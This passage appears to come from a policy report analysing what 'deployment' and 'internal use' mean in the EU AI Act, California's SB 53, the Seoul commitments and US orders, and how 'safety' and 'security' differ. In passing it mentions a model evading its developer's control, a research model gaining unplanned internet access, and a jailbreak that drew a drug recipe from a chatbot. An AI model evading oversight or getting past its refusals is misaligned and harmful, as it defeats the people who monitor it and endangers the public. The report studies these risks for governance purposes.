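His most direct argument is about "own use". The Act applies to anyone who puts an AI system into service, which includes supplying it for the provider's own use in the Union. The definition of an AI system does not distinguish between tools for customers and tools for staff. The assistant that the Dublin engineers open on day 10 plainly fits this wording, except that nobody yet knows how courts will interpret "in the Union" when, for example, the model runs on servers in another country.

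Pistillo also tries an argument based on "placing on the market". The Act leaves "commercial activity" undefined, so he borrows from the Commission's guide to product rules, where it means providing goods "in a business related context", and from a 2023 regulation on deforestation, where it extends to use in a trader's own business. A company could then place a model on the market by giving it to its own employees. He has doubts about this reading because it strains the ordinary meaning of "market" and would leave almost no difference between the Act's two triggers. He finds some support in the Commission's guidelines, which list use for "internal processes" as an example of placing on the market, but only if those processes are essential for providing a product or service to third parties or affect people's rights in the Union.

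The Act also applies to deployers in the Union. Since the company's staff use the assistant in Dublin, the company would be its deployer as well as its developer, wherever it had built the assistant. This seems right, but a deployer's duties differ from a provider's, so being a deployer would not by itself subject the company to the rules for developers of general-purpose models.

Under the last route, the Act covers providers and deployers outside the Union if someone uses the system's output inside it. Even if the company kept the model in San Francisco, the Act would apply once the Dublin engineers worked from research results the model had generated. Under a literal reading, one emailed report would be enough, so a court would probably look for some limit.

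All this helps more with systems than with models, but the Act's duties for frontier developers mostly apply to models. Those duties begin only when the developer places the model on the market, so the company could argue that the model inside the assistant remains outside the Act until day 180. In response, Pistillo cites Recital 97, under which a model "should be considered to be placed on the market" when its provider builds it into the provider's own system and puts that system into service. Staff can do little with a model that has no tools, permissions or interface, so nearly every serious internal use would qualify.

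The argument depends heavily on this step, which is open to challenge. A recital can help to interpret an article but cannot override one, as Pistillo himself argues about a different recital. Recital 97 also says that the duties do not apply to a model used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Staff use of the model to run a product that customers already depend on may well be essential, but this is much less clear for experiments to develop a successor that may not exist for another year.

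### The research exclusions

Under Article 2(6), the Act does not apply to systems and models whose "sole purpose", both in development and in service, is scientific research and development. The model in the example does not qualify because the company always meant to sell it. A model that a company builds only to do AI research, and never releases, would be a harder case.

Recital 25 contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research, but the Act defines neither. Pistillo draws the distinction from the EU's regulation of chemicals, where scientific research takes place under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research includes scaling up production in a pilot plant. By analogy, training a model with a hidden flaw to study that flaw would be scientific research. A system that searches for ways to use the company's chips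 more efficiently would be product-oriented, and the Act would apply to it.

The analogy is suggestive but weak, because software has no obvious unit equivalent to a tonne and, as Pistillo concedes, some scientific projects are enormous, such as the Large Hadron Collider. He also mentions that EU data protection law defines scientific research broadly, including technological development and privately funded work. If the Court of Justice preferred that view, a model built solely for in-house AI research might well be exempt.

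Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity on a system or model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. The company might claim that everything up to day 180 is development. In Pistillo's view, the exclusion covers work on the model and ends when staff start using it, so it would apply only to days 0 to 10. That follows if staff use counts as putting the model into service, but the two sides disagree about whether it does, and Article 2(8) cannot settle the question.

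Kwon and Casper reach much the same view of the EU Act, but they cite Pistillo for most of it, so their paper adds little independent support. *EU Commission* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Orrick, says that the Commission's AI Office had promised to clarify which duties apply during development, but that the guidelines offered no significant explanation. Under the Commission's timetable, it has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, so a company could be fined over a question that no court has answered.

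### How SB 53 covers internal use

California avoided much of this difficulty by leaving staff use out of "deploy" and regulating it as internal use. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk lists a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" as separate activities. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model used internally gets around the company's oversight and other risks from internal use. The framework must also describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". Every three months, the developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Reports of serious incidents must state whether internal use was involved.

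The quarterly summaries are confidential and exempt from California's public records law. Even specialists can easily confuse them with the public transparency report. In an otherwise useful chart comparing the two state laws, Gluck mistakenly describes the transparency report as requiring publication of the internal-use summaries. Someone relying on the chart would look on a company's website for a document that only a few state officials may see.

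SB 53 does not define several important words, including "extensively". Suppose only 30 of the company's 3,000 employees have the model on day 10, but it runs around the clock and writes most of the code for its successor. The company barely uses the model if use is measured by headcount, but uses it extensively if use is measured by share of work. SB 53 does not specify which measure applies, so the company initially decides whether it must carry out a review before day 10.

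SB 53 doesn't define "third party" either. It defines "affiliate" so that the state can add up the revenue of a corporate group, but it leaves open whether a developer deploys a model by giving it to a sister company. If that counts as deployment, the developer must publish a transparency report; otherwise, thousands of people at the sister company could use the model as internal users.

The timetable is also loose. If the three-month period starts on day 10, the first summary reaches the state around day 101 and the second around day 192, when the experimental version is already public. A developer may also choose "another reasonable schedule" if it informs the state in writing. If it chose to report every six months, officials might hear nothing about the model's internal use until day 192. New York copied this provision, but its state office must agree to the schedule. Both states require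 summaries of "any assessment", so a developer may have little to send if its framework does not call for frequent assessments.

SB 53 requires a yearly review of only three definitions: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". New York may be able to clarify its terms more easily. Its regulator can make rules under the RAISE Act, as Gluck notes, and could use them to explain what "extensively" means.

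### Three gaps in oversight

Kwon and Casper compared the EU, Californian, New York and federal texts and found three gaps in how they deal with internal deployment. One is ambiguity about scope, including the undefined term "extensively" and the unclear limits of the EU's research exclusions.

They also object that regulators assess models at fixed points, although internal systems keep changing. Between day 10 and day 180, engineers might retrain the model on the company's own code, give it new tools and connect it to other models. Customers usually want stable versions, but the company's own staff don't need them. If the company judges each change to be minor, it doesn't have to make a new disclosure, even though the changes together may produce a far more capable system. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models ties reassessment to changes in capability, but the developer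 still judges when a change is material.

The remaining gap in the two state laws is the limited information regulators can get about models kept inside a company. Regulators can learn about a released model from customers' complaints, researchers' tests and news reports, but they don't have these sources for an internal model. To establish jurisdiction, a regulator may need to know how much computing power a model took to train, but it can't demand that figure without jurisdiction. New York's disclosure statements identify the developers but do not list their internal models. The summaries in both states don't include the underlying test data, and neither law provides a way to verify them. Kwon and Casper contrast this with US nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site, and with medicines, where companies submit trial protocols before testing begins.

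The comparison is too harsh on the federal bill in placing the start of enforcement at the point when a system leaves the company. The fine of at least $1 million a day would also apply to a developer that failed to take part in the testing programme, whether or not it had released anything. The argument that the Department of Energy might not know whom to fine is stronger.

The paper analyzes legal wording and reports no case in which a company used one of these gaps to avoid a duty. Better wording would also solve only part of the problem. If every legislature adopted the engineer's definition, developers would owe more duties on day 10, but regulators would still have no independent way to learn that a model existed or that engineers had changed it.

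### The case for leaving internal use out

Legislators had reasonable grounds for attaching the main legal duties to a model's release, which has a date that outsiders can check. Use by a company's own staff, by contrast, often begins gradually. One engineer tries the model, then a team adopts it, and after a few months the company relies heavily on it. Any legal threshold within that process is somewhat arbitrary, and Kwon and Casper accept that a poorly chosen one could burden legitimate research and discourage useful experiments.

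Employees also differ from the public in that the company knows who they are, controls what they can access and can withdraw that access. There is a case for secrecy too, because an unreleased model may be among the most valuable things a company owns, and a description of its abilities would interest competitors and foreign intelligence services.

Another reason for excluding staff use is the duties that deployment triggers. A transparency report is mainly a way to tell customers and the public what a model is for, which languages it handles and how to contact its developer. If "deploy" included staff use, a company might have to publish such a report for every substantially modified version that its engineers tried, including those they soon abandoned.

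These are good reasons not to treat staff use as a release, but they don't show that staff use should carry no duties. Kwon and Casper point out that internal versions often have weaker safeguards and wider permissions than public ones. The assistant in the example can change the company's software, which a customer's chatbot can't do. Some of the dangers SB 53 is meant to address, such as a model evading its developer's control, could arise before any customer has seen the model. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 after a research model gained limited internet access.

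California's compromise of confidential summaries for internal use and public reports for release meets most of the objections, but it would work better with a clearer threshold. Kwon and Casper suggest asking whether the company relies on a system for important work, whether the system can access sensitive infrastructure, and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. They also consider a threshold based on the total computing power used to run a model, which would be harder to manipulate but might not reflect the danger very well.

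### Staff use as a stage of its own

Companies have begun to add their own checks near day 10. In the same post, OpenAI set out a requirement for a review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that his company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research (work on making models more capable). He described this as an experiment. If the wait ran from the end of training, engineers at a company with the same rule could not use the model on day 10 to start building a successor, but its legal department could perhaps use it to draft contracts.

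Anthropic's rule calls for more caution with AI research than with any other internal use. Pistillo's interpretation of the EU Act is compatible with this, because he regards such research as product-oriented and therefore covered. But if science is defined as broadly as in data protection law, a model built only for AI research could be exempt, and the Act would then allow the use that Anthropic delays.

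Both companies can change these rules, but California law might require them to follow the rules they publish. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own published framework, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. If a company included a staff-use stage in its framework, it would have to follow that stage and publicly justify any material change within 30 days. The state would then enforce the company's own definition of when internal use begins. That definition would be more precise than "extensively", but it would also confirm Karen Hao's worry about companies' definitions in regulation.

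## What deployment means in company pledges

Before California or New York legislated on deployment, leading developers had promised to take care over it. The best-known promises are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the Seoul summit. Sixteen organisations agreed to them at first, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Zhipu, and more joined later. No regulator enforces the commitments, so critics who object to how a company interprets "deploying" can only try to change its interpretation through public pressure.

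### The wording of the Seoul commitments

In paragraph I of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced by AGORA, the companies promise to assess the risks of their frontier models "across the AI lifecycle, including before deploying that model or system". They should consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". In paragraph IV, they promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below limits they have set in advance.

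Other passages concern openness. The companies pledge to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations" and suitable uses. Paragraph VII commits them to "public transparency" about how they carry out their promises, except where this would increase risk or reveal too much commercially sensitive information. In paragraph VIII they agree to explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" help assess the risks.

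The Frontier AI Safety Commitments define "frontier AI" and "home governments" but not "deploy", which they also use for introducing tools that help people recognise AI-generated content. Their only deadline is for a general safety framework, which each company was to publish by the next summit, in France. They don't specify when a company must report on a particular model.

The Californian developer in the earlier example would therefore have to assess its model's risks before day 10 if deployment includes use by staff, before day 180 if it means public access, and before day 210 if it means general availability. It would have no deadline for publishing a report under any of these readings.

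Some press reports also give the wrong date for the commitments. TIME and Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, placed the summit in February 2024. The UK government published the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 21 May.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025, Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model, labelled "experimental", without publishing safety results. On 2 April, a spokesperson for Google DeepMind, the division that develops Gemini, told Fortune that the company had run internal evaluations "before the model was released" and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*).

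Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, gave TechCrunch a fuller explanation on 3 April, saying there was no safety report because the release was experimental. She said Google used such releases to put a model out in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it. Google would publish a model card, which usually describes a model's safety tests, at the production launch. But TIME pointed out that Google had already opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

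The first model card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release, together with a "preview" version of the model. The campaign group PauseAI considers this version essentially the same as the experimental one. The card had only a brief section on safety tests and did not mention outside testers. On 28 April Google added a 17-page document that detailed specific evaluations and reported "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking. It also mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them.

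On 29 August, 60 UK parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which now lists 63 signatories, asked Google DeepMind to define deployment so that "when a model is publicly accessible, it is deployed". It also asked for a timetable for future safety reports, the names of the governments and outside groups that test each model, and the dates of their tests.

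Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul ones. It said that outside testers, including the British government's AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025), took part in "rigorous safety checks" on its models, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". It named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis among the other testers. It told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 with the institute only after 25 March.

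### Whether Google broke its promise

Because the commitments set no deadline for reporting on a model, Google did not violate their wording by publishing a thin model card after 22 days and a proper account after 34. If the commitments were a contract, a court would probably require reporting within a reasonable time, and five weeks seems long for a product that anyone can use. But they are not a contract, and even PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* accuses Google of violating only "the spirit" of paragraph I.

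The "experimental" label matters little for paragraph I. If Google evaluated the model before 25 March, as it told Fortune, it assessed the risks before the public release, whatever it called that release. The report may have been late because the evaluations were unfinished in March, or because Google took a while to write them up. The commitments also gave the British institute no special right to test the model. A "home government" is that of the country where a company has its headquarters, which for Google is the United States, even though Google DeepMind is based in London.

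The critics' case is stronger on paragraph VIII, which PauseAI accused Google of violating explicitly. Reporters asked in April whether the British or American institutes had tested the model, and Google left the question unanswered for more than four months, so it was hardly explaining how governments are involved. Google could argue that the paragraph concerns its general process for assessing risks, not every model, and that this paragraph also sets no deadline.

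Another Google promise applies more clearly to this case. Nolan and Kahn recount that at the White House in July 2023, Google pledged to publish reports for major public releases of models more powerful than the existing state of the art. A model open to everyone is surely a public release, and Google's spokesperson had called this one "released".

Chalmers's method of elimination, which here means restating the dispute without the word "deployed", shows how much of the argument was about the word. The parliamentarians can say that anyone could use the model before Google had published its safety results. Google can say that it had tested the model and meant to publish the results with the production version. Both statements can be true. The two sides would still disagree about whether people should get the safety results at the same time as the model, and no definition settles that. Accepting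 the letter's definition of deployment would have changed less than agreeing to the request for a timetable, because Google could have accepted the definition and still published its reports a month late.

Google's practice is partly defensible, because experimental versions may change quickly and a detailed report on each could be out of date within weeks. But that doesn't explain why Google couldn't have given users a short summary of tests it had already run.

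The label looks more like a misunderstanding than an evasion. Doshi gave her reason openly, and she was describing when Google publishes model cards, not interpreting the Seoul text. Google's August reply didn't rely on the label either. The claim that experimental releases were "limited" is harder to excuse, because Google knew how many people had access.

The August reply is more troubling because the spokesperson described the institute's checks as "part of our development process". Most readers would take this to mean that the institute had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before its public release. The description could be literally true, since Google kept developing the model after March. It would count as strategic under the standard LaCroix and colleagues propose, because Google could have foreseen that it would mislead. It is less clear that Google met the stricter test of knowing it would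 mislead, since Google knew the dates but also gave them to TIME, which counts against a plan to deceive.

Other signatories besides Google also reported late or not at all. OpenAI took 22 days to publish a safety report on its Deep Research tool, released in February 2025, and by late August xAI had published none for Grok 4, released in July. OpenAI declined to write one for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models did better on many benchmarks. This argument fits the Seoul commitments fairly well, because they apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A definition can therefore also let a company avoid reporting, but outsiders can at least check OpenAI's claim against test scores, whereas they have no comparable way to check whether a release is "experimental".

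### Early access for the British government

Well before the Seoul summit, the British government believed it had secured access to new models. In his June *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023), Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had "committed to give early or priority access to models" for research and safety. "Early" suggests access before the public, while "priority" might only mean access ahead of other researchers. A week later, The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) said it was still unclear what type of data the companies had pledged to share.

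On 2 November 2023, at the end of the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, Sunak announced a "landmark agreement" under which governments and AI companies would jointly test the safety of new models "before they are released" (*Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). The UK government's press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, quoted him as saying "before and after they are released". UKTN (2023) reported the same day that it was unclear whether the agreement was voluntary or binding.

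The commitments in the published record of the session are much weaker. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement by the summit's chair, reports that governments and company leaders "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests. They acknowledged that someone should assess the risks of new models "before and after they are deployed". Developers were responsible for safety testing, and governments for ensuring that outside evaluations took place for models "developed within their countries". The American government would therefore be responsible for ensuring the evaluation of a Californian model. The statement contains no commitment by any company to give the British institute a model, let alone by a certain date.

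A company that ran its own tests before launch and gave the institute access afterwards could therefore say it had acted in line with the statement, but not with Sunak's announcement.

In 2024, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, accused OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta of breaking promises by not sharing models with the institute before deployment. It called this a "strong signal" that companies should not be trusted to keep safety commitments that conflict with their business interests. Readers asked where the companies had made this commitment, and nobody in the discussion could find it in writing. One participant still thought the companies had probably made "some kind of verbal or handshake agreement" and broken its spirit, but conceded that it would be wrong to accuse them of violating specific written commitments. The newsletter's opening paragraph now describes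 the evidence more cautiously.

This may have been a false agreement of the kind Chalmers describes, in which ministers thought they had obtained access and the companies thought they had endorsed a principle. Executives may also have promised more in private than the statement records. The newsletter's defenders argued that if the companies had made no such promise, they would have said so when journalists asked. This is some evidence of a promise, but a company negotiating with British officials would have had good reason not to contradict their prime minister in public. If the companies knew officials were relying on a promise they had not made, they should have corrected them at least privately, and failing to do so would be a different fault from breaking a promise.

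The AI Security Institute was more positive. In its *Fourth progress report* (2024), the chair wrote that the institute had tested one frontier model before deployment and had seen "real engagement" from leading companies since "the testing agreement at Bletchley". One model in about six months isn't many, but the institute was still recruiting its first 30 or so researchers. It also depended on the companies' goodwill, so it had little reason to complain publicly.

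Access has since become much more substantial but is still voluntary. In October 2025 the law firm Burges Salmon described how the institute had repeatedly tested the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. The testers could use versions without the normal refusals and could read the private reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor. They found more than a dozen vulnerabilities, and OpenAI made fixes in response.

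Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 but withheld it from the public. The institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and it published its findings six days after the announcement. The institute has no regulatory power, and companies do not tell it how they train their models. It also keeps much of its research private, so the public often can't tell when it received a model or how long it had for testing.

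### Thirty days before "release"

American officials have sometimes used clearer terms than "deployment". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes earlier agreements under which Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST, the US standards agency, access to major new models "prior to and following their public release". That phrase may leave unclear whether release through a waiting list or a paid trial counts as public, but it plainly excludes use by a company's own staff.

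President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is less clear. Its section on "Secure Frontier Model Deployment" tells agencies to design a voluntary framework for giving the government access to "covered frontier models". This access would last at most 30 days and come before the developer's planned release of the model to "other trusted partners". The order doesn't define "release" or "deployment". It defines "covered frontier models" only by telling the National Security Agency's director to identify them using a classified test of their hacking abilities.

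In the order, the access period of up to 30 days comes before a release to "other trusted partners", a group that would presumably include operators of critical infrastructure. The public might get the model weeks later or never. Many readers have nevertheless taken the sentence to be about public release. A legal summary on Mondaq, for example, describes access "30 days before public release". The summary also omits the words "up to", which make 30 days a maximum, so a developer that gave the government one day would arguably comply. An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press.

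OpenAI's GPT-5.6 illustrates the difference, although the company launched it before the framework was ready. At the government's request, OpenAI gave the model to a small group of trusted partners on 26 June. The administration had approved a broad launch by 8 July (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, 2026). If "release" meant the partners' access, a full 30-day period would have begun on 27 May. If it meant public access, the period would have begun around 8 June at the earliest, and the partners could have had the model while the government was still testing it.

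The framework may define "deployment", but the administration has not published it. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) listed several things that were still unknown in October, including which models the framework covers and whether companies may still share models with foreign governments. A ban on sharing could end the British institute's early access to American models, despite what the companies promised Sunak.

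According to the AI Now Institute, only participating companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, see the details. These companies may therefore have a clear definition of "release" that the public can't use to judge whether they complied. A Semafor columnist gave the more forgiving explanation that the government had little to withhold because it had not yet worked out much of a method.

"Voluntary" is ambiguous here too. The order explicitly rules out using the section to create a mandatory licence, so a developer can legally decline to take part. But on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, concludes that the framework is voluntary in name only. He is a strong critic of the administration, though he accepts that the action against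 Anthropic may have been legitimate. Whether or not it was, his inference that companies are under pressure to take part seems sound, because any company thinking of declining would remember what had happened to Anthropic.

### Why negotiators leave words vague

Diplomats use the phrase "constructive ambiguity" for wording that negotiators leave vague so that parties who disagree can sign the same text. One well-known example is UN Security Council Resolution 242 of 1967, which called for Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The English text has no "the" before "territories" and does not specify whether it means all of them. The Council adopted the resolution unanimously, and governments have argued about the missing word ever since.

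Scholars have found advantages in this kind of drafting. Eric Eisenberg argued in *Ambiguity as Strategy in Organizational Communication* (1984) that vague language can help people with different views work towards a shared goal and leave an organisation room to adapt. He recognised that it also helps speakers deny an inconvenient meaning later. In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal argued that parties can reach agreements more easily when the terms are imprecise or not legally binding, and can tighten them as they learn more, but can also evade them more easily.

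The Seoul commitments had to suit companies with very different businesses. Meta and Mistral published models for anyone to download, Amazon sold access to models through its cloud service, and Samsung built AI into consumer products. A definition of deployment that suited one company might have been awkward for another. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* quotes Sunak calling it a "world first" for so many leading companies from different parts of the globe to agree to the same commitments. Some of them might not have signed if the wording had been more exact.

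It is unclear whether the drafters left "deploying" undefined on purpose. They were certainly vague by choice in some places, since the commitments use "as appropriate" four times. But readers can see that "as appropriate" leaves a company free to choose, while an undefined "deploying" looks like a firm condition until a company and its critics disagree about what it means. The drafters themselves may not have noticed the problem.

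Vagueness is also more dangerous in a pledge than in most treaties. Two governments that dispute a clause can renegotiate, go to a tribunal, or retaliate. The people a safety pledge is meant to protect are not parties to it and can do none of these things, so in practice the company's interpretation prevails. The ambiguity can also hurt companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were accused of breaking a promise about access that they may never have made, and they had no agreed text they could use to clear themselves.

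Vagueness seems defensible for questions that nobody could answer well in 2024, such as how much risk is intolerable or which outside tests are appropriate. It is much less defensible for the timing of a report. Companies know when they open a model to the public, so they could have agreed to a deadline counted from that day without any advance in science. Some might have refused to sign, but the public would have learned something useful from that.

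A weaker rule could probably have kept all the signatures. The commitments could have required each company to define deployment in the safety framework it already had to publish, and to state there how soon after deployment it would report. Meta and Amazon could have given different answers. Google would have had to defend its "experimental" category before releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of nine days afterwards.

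## Safety and security

The companies at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit called their promises safety commitments but didn't define "safety". Nine months later, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that the institute's work would stay the same. Both words have several technical meanings, so how much changes when one replaces the other depends on which meanings are intended.

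### What "safety" means

Safety engineers study the harm that a product or process can do to its surroundings. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) takes their definition from an international guide for standards writers, which defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Society's values determine how much risk is tolerable, so a safe product can still hurt people occasionally, as cars and medicines do. Similarly, the EU's General Product Safety Regulation of 2023 defines a safe product as one that presents no risk, or only an acceptable minimum, in normal or reasonably foreseeable use. Manufacturers therefore have to plan for predictable misuse.

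In this tradition, safety is a property of the whole system, not of any one component. Suppose the model in the hospital's dosing system recommends a dangerous dose once in 10,000 prescriptions, and the hospital issues 200,000 prescriptions a year. If an infusion pump follows the model directly, about 20 patients a year get a dangerous dose. If a pharmacist checks every recommendation and catches 99% of the errors, the figure falls to 0.2, or one patient every five years. The model is the same in both cases, so testing it alone can't show whether the hospital is safe. The engineers also can't calculate whether one patient every five years is tolerable.

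Machine learning researchers have often used "safety" more narrowly, to mean preventing accidents. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016), which set much of the field's early technical agenda, dealt with "unintended and harmful behavior" caused by poor design and treated defence against attackers as a related but separate field. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines AI safety similarly, as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use.

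Many researchers on advanced AI use "safety" to mean preventing catastrophe. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) collect examples of this usage in *What Is AI Safety?*. One is a 2024 paper in which several prominent researchers describe the AI safety problem as the danger that advanced AI could threaten humanity's survival or permanently disempower it. A chatbot that regularly libels people would not be a safety problem in this sense.

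Harding and Kirk-Giannini favour the broadest meaning. Under their Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI. Work on biased lending and invasions of privacy then counts as much as work on AI that escapes human control. They think many researchers would accept this definition if asked but treat bias and privacy as marginal in practice. The definition still leaves out research on whether a company's power is legitimate, on justice for people whom AI has already harmed, and on ways AI could improve political life.

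They give two reasons for preferring it. It explains why projects as different as philosophical arguments about power-seeking and software that detects unusual inputs belong to one field. They also argue that it would reduce harm, because a field's boundaries affect who gets funding and whom politicians invite to give evidence. The first reason is convincing. The second is a prediction about institutions, and governments may respond to such a broad word by picking the harms they care about and choosing a narrower name, roughly as happened in London.

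### What "security" means

In computing, a system's owner writes a security policy that divides the system's possible states into authorised and unauthorised ones. A breach is any entry into an unauthorised state. If a hospital's policy lets only doctors change a dose, a nurse who borrows a doctor's password to correct an obvious overdose commits a security breach while preventing a safety failure.

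AI security often means protecting the AI system itself. Lin and colleagues define it as resilience against intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations. Defenders try to protect secrets, prevent tampering and keep the service available. An attacker might steal a model's weights or plant false examples in its training data.

National security means protecting a country. Singhal quotes the political scientist Arnold Wolfers's classic definition of security as the objective absence of threats to a society's values and the subjective absence of fear that someone will attack those values. A model can threaten national security even if no one has attacked the model. For example, a government would worry about a model that taught a terrorist to make nerve gas, even while working perfectly.

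Engineers distinguish safety from security by intent or by direction, and the two tests sometimes give different results. Lin and colleagues use intent, so accidents belong to safety and attacks to security. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, uses direction, so safety protects the surroundings from the system and security protects the system from its surroundings. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, use direction to distinguish the aims of safety and security, and intent to distinguish the typical threats.

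The distinction by intent matters because a defence against accidents may be useless against an attacker. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with messages sent over a network. In a simplified version, the hospital's software sends the pump a dose of 25 milligrams with a check number, 7, which is the sum of the digits. If interference turns the 25 into 85, the digits add up to 13 instead of 7, so the pump rejects the message. But an attacker who wants to cause an overdose can send 85 with the correct check number, 13. To prevent this, the hospital needs a code that depends on a secret key as well as the message.

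Probabilities mislead in the same way. Suppose the dosing model's one error in 10,000 always comes from a rare combination of drugs, which the hospital encounters by chance about 20 times a year. Someone who discovers the combination can enter it as often as they like, including after the pharmacist has gone home. Qi and colleagues explain that security specialists therefore prefer to plan for the worst case, while safety specialists can often estimate accident rates from past data.

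The two ways of drawing the line, by intent and by direction of harm, conflict when someone misuses a system that is working normally. If a fraudster asks a chatbot for a polite letter and uses it to steal from pensioners, his intent suggests a security problem, but the harm runs from the system to the world, which makes it a safety problem by direction. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 includes malicious use under safety and reserves security for resistance to technical interference. Lin and colleagues object that this broad use of "safety" hides differences in the expertise needed. They are right about the expertise, but their own definition makes the fraudster's case hard to classify, because he attacked the pensioners, not the chatbot.

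### One recipe, several verdicts

The verdicts can differ widely on a real incident. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) mentions that an early model from the Chinese company DeepSeek was easy to jailbreak and reportedly gave a user a recipe for methamphetamine. Jailbreaking a model means wording a request so that the model answers something its developer trained it to refuse.

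| Meaning | Was this a failure? |
|---|---|
| Safety as tolerable risk | Possibly. Developers can foresee such tricks, so the recipe is a hazard. Whether the risk is tolerable depends on how much the answer helps someone who could find recipes elsewhere and still needs chemicals and equipment. |
| Safety as the absence of accidents | No, because the user did it on purpose. |
| Safety as the absence of catastrophe | No, though the same trick might work for a dangerous virus. |
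| Safety as the prevention of any harm from AI | Yes, if the recipe contributed to harm. Research on preventing such answers is AI safety in any case. |
| Security as enforcing a policy | Yes, if the developer's policy forbids drug recipes, even if nobody ever used this one. |
| Security as protecting the AI system | Yes, if the refusals are part of what needs protecting. No, if the question is whether anyone stole data or weights. |
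| National security | Probably not, because it is a matter for the police. |

Someone can therefore consistently call the incident a safety failure, a security failure, both or neither. Lin and colleagues would call the jailbreak a security breach that can lead to a safety failure. Qi and colleagues describe a similar dispute over chatbots that explain how to build a bomb. Both sides of that dispute can be right. Critics dismissed such jailbreaks because the instructions were naive and impractical, which is a point about safety. Security researchers answered that an attacker had defeated a critical part of the system, and that the same weakness would matter more in a more capable model.

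Small changes to the facts can alter whether an incident counts as a safety failure or a security failure. If the user had simply asked for the recipe and the model had supplied it, there would have been no attack, and accident researchers would treat the incident as a safety failure. If the user had downloaded the model and removed its refusals on his own computer, there would have been no security breach in the computing sense, because he would own that copy and set its policy, but the recipe would be just as dangerous. Some users are also hard to classify as attackers. Qi and colleagues cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot from 2016, to show what can happen when ordinary people provoke a system out of curiosity or for fun.

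Reports about safety training can mislead when they don't distinguish ordinary requests from attacks. Suppose training reduces a model's dangerous answers to ordinary requests from 20% to 1%, but a skilled attacker still succeeds 90% of the time. The headline "safety training fails" would be accurate only for attacks. Qi and colleagues recommend that evaluators report the two results separately.

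The choice of word can also determine who gets funding. Qi and colleagues cite a US National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems that explicitly excluded research on protecting such systems from adversaries. A scientist who considered jailbreaks a central safety problem would have had to apply elsewhere, for example to a separate military programme on deception and attacks. The same misunderstanding could leave a gap in a law if academics campaign for AI safety rules, assuming that these cover attackers, while officials used to treating safety and security separately write rules that only cover accidents. Qi and colleagues present this as a hypothetical and don't identify a law in which it happened.

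### Whether AI developers misuse the engineers' words

Khlaaf argues that AI researchers have borrowed the vocabulary of safety engineering without its methods, and that customers and regulators may feel safer than they should as a result. She mainly disputes the idea that a system is safe if it does what people want. In engineering, a system requirement is a statement of what a system should do, and she considers following human values, often called alignment, to be one such requirement. A system can meet all its requirements and still hurt people, either because the intention behind it was harmful or because its designers overlooked something.

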